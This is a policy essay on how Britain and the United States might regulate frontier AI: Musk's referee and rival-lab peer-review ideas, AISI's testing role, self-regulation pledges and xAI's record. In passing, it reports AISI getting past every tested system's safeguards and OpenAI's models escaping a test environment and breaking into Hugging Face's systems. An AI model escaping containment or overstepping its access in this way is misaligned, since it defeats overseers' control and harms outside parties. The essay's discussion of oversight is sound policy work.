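Sunak's government left office in July 2024 without introducing a bill on frontier AI. Labour won that month's election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government promised to seek suitable legislation but named no bill. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

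By then several groups were asking for more. In September, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

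On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but that its work "starts with understanding what we are in fact dealing with". Sunak, from a different party, had taken a similar view three years earlier.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. His example was that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until it created an inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. But the example supports a different conclusion, because Parliament created the inspectorate through the Factory Act, which gave inspectors the right to enter the mills. They did not need the owners' permission, whereas AISI depends on the labs' permission.

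The government did make one legislative move that month. In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. One idea was to have organisations identify and report near misses involving AI. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules ministers make under an Act) to follow.

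Smith, who opposes the clause, thinks it goes much further. On her reading, a developer anywhere in the world could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. But these considerable powers would apply because an essential service relied on the model, so a lab could presumably train a dangerous model and stay outside the bill as long as no such service used it.

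Reynolds ruled out anything broader in his BBC interview. According to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said that addressing AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. He argued that no single country could regulate frontier AI alone, and that competition between the United States and China was driving much of the race. He said that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Musk had similarly told Sunak that safety efforts would be "pointless" without China's participation.

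Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Single jurisdictions do pass such laws, as California has, but many leading American labs are based there, which gives the state power over them that Britain lacks. Byrne's argument depends on companies wanting British customers enough to accept British rules.

Musk wanted insight to prepare the way for oversight. In Britain, the wish to keep that insight has become an argument against oversight. Sunak's main reason for waiting should have weakened as AISI learned more, but Reynolds's reason gets stronger as AISI's early access becomes more useful, because Britain then has more to lose by upsetting the companies that grant it. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American tools.

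### Ways to end the waiting

A government that agrees with Musk that insight should come before oversight can still decide in advance when the first step ends. The simplest way is to set a deadline. Ministers could give themselves a year to study frontier AI, after which they must either introduce a bill or explain to Parliament why none is needed. The date would be somewhat arbitrary, and ministers could miss it, but a law passed at the start could bring basic duties into force automatically if they did.

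A threshold would tie the decision to what models can do. Parliament could, for instance, require a developer to prove that its safeguards work before releasing any model that completes a certain hacking test. Britain already has testers who could judge when a model has crossed the threshold. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, Constantin reported, but no law specifies what should follow such a result. The committee names the lack of agreed risk thresholds as the first gap in Britain's framework. But a threshold works only if testers have access to the model and the model performs to its full ability in their tests, so this option needs a legal right of access more than a deadline does.

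Parliament could instead pass temporary rules now and let them expire after two or three years unless it votes to renew them. This suits a technology that officials only partly understand, because a mistaken rule would expire without a repeal. Companies might put off complying, hoping the rules will lapse, and some temporary laws last a long time. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2000. To avoid that, the government would have to publish what it had learned before each vote, so MPs could judge whether the rules were still worth having.

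## Step three: choosing the referee

At Bletchley Park, Musk advised having a neutral referee, but by July 2026 he was proposing that the AI companies fill that role. Rival labs would probably be good at finding faults in a model, but they have too much money at stake to decide what should be done about them. A government agency is better placed to decide that, using evidence from testers the labs do not control.

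### What a referee does

At Bletchley Park, Musk described a body that would be independent of the AI companies, as a football referee is of the teams. Unlike a referee, it would start without a rulebook and have no power to halt the companies' work. It could observe the companies from the inside and report what it saw.

Musk has used "referee" for three jobs: an observer, who finds out what companies are building and warns people about it; a tester, who examines the models; and an enforcer, who can delay a release or punish a company that breaks a rule. In 2017 he wanted regulators who could make every company pause. They were enforcers, and would have needed a tester's evidence. On 1 November 2023 he asked only for an observer, and the next day he treated that as the minimum. His 2026 proposal makes rival labs the testers and keeps government as an enforcer of last resort.

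Sport also separates the people who write the rules from the people who apply them. Musk expected AI companies to help write their own rules. A bad rule in sport mostly hurts people who chose to play, but AI rules have to protect people who never chose to take part, so the companies should not have the final say over them.

### Peer review by rivals

Musk described his new plan in an interview with The Economist, published on 23 July 2026. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wanted the leading companies to hold a call "once every few weeks" about safety and security. Competitors would also get a week or two to inspect each new model before its release. He wanted this to begin "immediately" and thought even six months was a long wait. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* adds that Chinese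 labs would take part, and that reviewers would report dangers to both Washington and Beijing.

The government would act only if a lab flagged a security problem and the developer was not working to fix it. Il Foglio's *Elon Musk’s version* (2026), an AI-written summary of the interview, gives a stricter condition, in which several labs would have to consider the model dangerous. Acting on one lab's objection lets any lab bring the government in against a competitor, but requiring several objections lets a few friendly labs protect each other.

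Musk reasoned that officials who lack "a deep technical understanding" and are not building frontier models will find it hard to know whether a model should be released. He said competitors "have an incentive to keep the others honest". Huamani (2026) printed the remark in full in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

He had expressed a similar doubt to Sunak in 2023 that governments could keep up, but he still named government as the referee. In 2026 he used the doubt to argue for giving the job to someone else. In both years, his first step was for people with access to look, and his last was compulsion.

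The doubt was more reasonable in 2023, when Britain was just founding its testing institute, AISI. AISI has since found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, so governments can evidently hire people who understand the technology. Musk has a better point about the decision to release a system. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did not settle whether OpenAI should have released it. But that decision depends partly on how much risk the public should accept for a useful product, and engineers at a rival lab have no special knowledge of that.

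Rival labs know how models fail because they build similar ones, and they already own the computers needed to run large tests. Their motives would matter less, at least when they report a specific fault, because others can check it. If a lab reports a way around a competitor's safeguards, anyone with access to the model can test the claim by repeating the attack.

Motives matter much more once a lab can delay a competitor's release. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter article on AI policy, points out that labs recoup much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, a two-week review could use up about 15 per cent of it. A lab could do a competitor real damage by raising a vague worry that took another two weeks to answer. Labs could also go easy on each other and expect the same in return.

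The review would also show each lab what its competitors had built, and a trailing lab would learn more than a leading one. In the same interview, Musk named Anthropic as the current leader, according to the partial transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). His proposal would therefore give xAI an early look at the industry's best models in exchange for showing its own. That doesn't make it a bad idea, but Anthropic might reasonably want a different reviewer.

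There is a good argument for including Chinese labs. Several of them publish open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, so checking them beforehand is especially valuable. But their inclusion is the part least likely to happen, because a White House that tried to keep new models from British testers is unlikely to let Chinese competitors see them first.

Peer review has worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. Like AI labs, the utilities had good reason to cooperate, because one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. But the labs compete for the same customers, while most of the utilities sold electricity in different regions. The utilities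 also inspected each other under a government regulator that could shut down a plant, which is much closer supervision than Musk proposed.

### Who could do the job

Three of Musk's competitors, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had published their own plans in the weeks before his interview. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single American-led body that could restrict access to dangerous ones. They disagreed about whether government should be "the sole final referee" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a release. Hassabis preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers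 under government supervision. Musk presented peer review as an addition to Hassabis's plan.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Access to models | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Good if well funded | High from the labs, lower from politicians | By consent, unless a law compels it | Strong, if a law grants it |
| Industry body | High, since labs can lend staff and computers | Low without outside supervision | Good among members | Weak if labs can leave |
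| Rival labs | Very high | Very low | None at present; a week or two under Musk's plan | None, except complaining to government |
| Independent evaluators | Varies | High, unless labs choose and pay them | Potentially the deepest, if labs allow it | None, except publicity |

A government agency can have all four qualities, but CAISI, the American one, does not yet. Third Way, a centrist think tank, argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable testing. It wants mandatory vetting, with failing models barred from the market. According to The Next Web, an early draft of the Trump administration's June 2026 executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, before the White House replaced that with the voluntary 30-day scheme.

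Ten days after Trump signed that order, the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5. So the government can already stop a developer, but it does so without published rules, roughly the reverse of the problem with Musk's 2023 referee. An agency that works this way could also treat companies unequally. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and Anthropic would have good reason to want written standards and a right of appeal.

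Supporters of an industry body think it could attract better staff and adapt faster. Hassabis wants the industry to fund it so that it can afford top researchers and the computing needed for large tests. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's Walker (2026) proposes that such a body set safety standards and verify voluntary audits under federal oversight. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues for binding rules that government can approve or change, as it does for FINRA. Labs already share information about threats through the industry's Frontier Model Forum, but according to the article, it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervision.

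Those missing features are central to the case against self-regulation. In his September 2026 Brookings Institution article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that self-regulation is not enough to ensure that labs make decisions in the public interest. He and Blair Levin explained in a 2024 Brookings article that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies cut corners for profit and leave society to deal with the consequences, which puts careful competitors at a disadvantage.

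Wheeler's argument also applies to Musk's plan, because a lab that expected a bad review could decline to take part. It applies much less to a supervised body with compulsory membership. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends roughly that compromise. The G7 would accept the companies' offer to help set standards, but give governments and civil society a place in the process and make the results enforceable.

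City Journal defends self-regulation on political grounds, pointing out that most Democrats and most Republicans do not know which party has the better plan for AI. Self-regulation may well be easier to introduce than a law, but that is little evidence that it would catch a dangerous model.

Independent evaluators have less experience of building frontier models than rival labs do, but unlike those labs, they gain nothing when a competitor is delayed. The need for them became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University argued in Fortune that the public knew about this and similar incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would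 have discovered them otherwise (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026).

Evaluators still need money. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that labs pay for shared testing tools while public-interest institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, carry out the evaluations. It also warns that no institution has yet done frontier evaluation at scale. A sensible system would let rivals report faults, independent evaluators check them, and an agency decide under published rules. Peer review could then be useful without giving any lab control over a competitor's launch.

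### The September slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower development so that safety work could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops inside the labs. He also wanted government regulation and coordination among democracies, and eventually with China. He accepted that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

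Musk quoted the essay on X about an hour later and added "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman agreed that afternoon, and that Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg said legal liability already gave each lab reason to be careful, and Huang saw no need for new laws.

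David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own benefit, for example by backing rules that they can afford and newcomers cannot. Noah (2026) shared this worry in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, although he rejected Trump's view that AI needs no regulation. He did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

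Capture is a real danger, especially if a few large labs write the standards. Sacks's test would not detect it, because even a sincere lab might wait for a rule that binds everyone rather than slow down alone and lose customers to its competitors. A better test would be to look at what the rules require and whom they exempt. A testing duty that applied only to frontier models would spare most start-ups, while an expensive licence for every AI developer would protect the leading companies.

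Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders was an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back better products. But American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and four executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one.

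Musk's peer review would create much more contact between the labs than those posts did. Calls about security flaws are fairly easy to defend, but calls that end with a competitor postponing a launch look more like collusion. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The problem would be smaller if an agency made the final decision, because the labs would only be supplying evidence.

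Trump chose self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that Trump called "morally binding". Basu reported that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. Amodei called it only "a start". Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the pledge left companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

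In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which was also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though Londono thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

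### Musk as a player

The best evidence that Musk has been consistent is his support for SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that OpenAI opposed. On 26 August 2024 he wrote on X that it was "a tough call and will make some people upset", but that California should probably pass it. According to CEPA, a policy think tank, the bill originally proposed a state division to create and enforce standards. Legislators had removed the division before Musk backed the bill, but it still required safety plans and outside audits for the most expensive models, and let the state's attorney general sue developers. It would also have applied to xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

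xAI has accepted some scrutiny since then. In July 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in 2026 it agreed to let CAISI test its models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, so xAI was late, but it did agree to be tested by a government whose technical judgement Musk was about to question.

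xAI has been much less willing to disclose its training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used. On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and violate the company's right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had also declined to sign the European code's chapters on transparency and copyright.

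Musk's 2023 advice was to accept a referee despite the annoyance, and he wanted the public to hear about concerns. A company that sues over a summary of its data is accepting little annoyance, though a defender could fairly say that a list of datasets reveals little about whether a model is dangerous, and that showing a secret to an inspector is different from publishing it.

xAI's absence from the Frontier Model Forum is harder to explain. Musk proposed that labs hold regular calls about security while xAI remained the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, where labs already share such information. His plan would go further, since Forum members do not show each other unreleased models, but joining would have been an obvious way to start. He did tell The Economist that he would talk to Altman, his opponent in court: "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

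Musk's support for a slowdown is also hard to reconcile with his remark in that interview that even if AI had a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", though it is possible to support slowing AI without supporting stopping it. Berkowitz found Musk's post surprising because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 pause letter.

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) makes the sharper criticism that the post required nothing of Musk. Altman promised the same day to give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had already done. Musk's three-word post included no such promise. He later signed the White House accord, which calls for outside audits, but *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pledge. xAI could match Altman's commitment without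 a new law or a competitor's consent.
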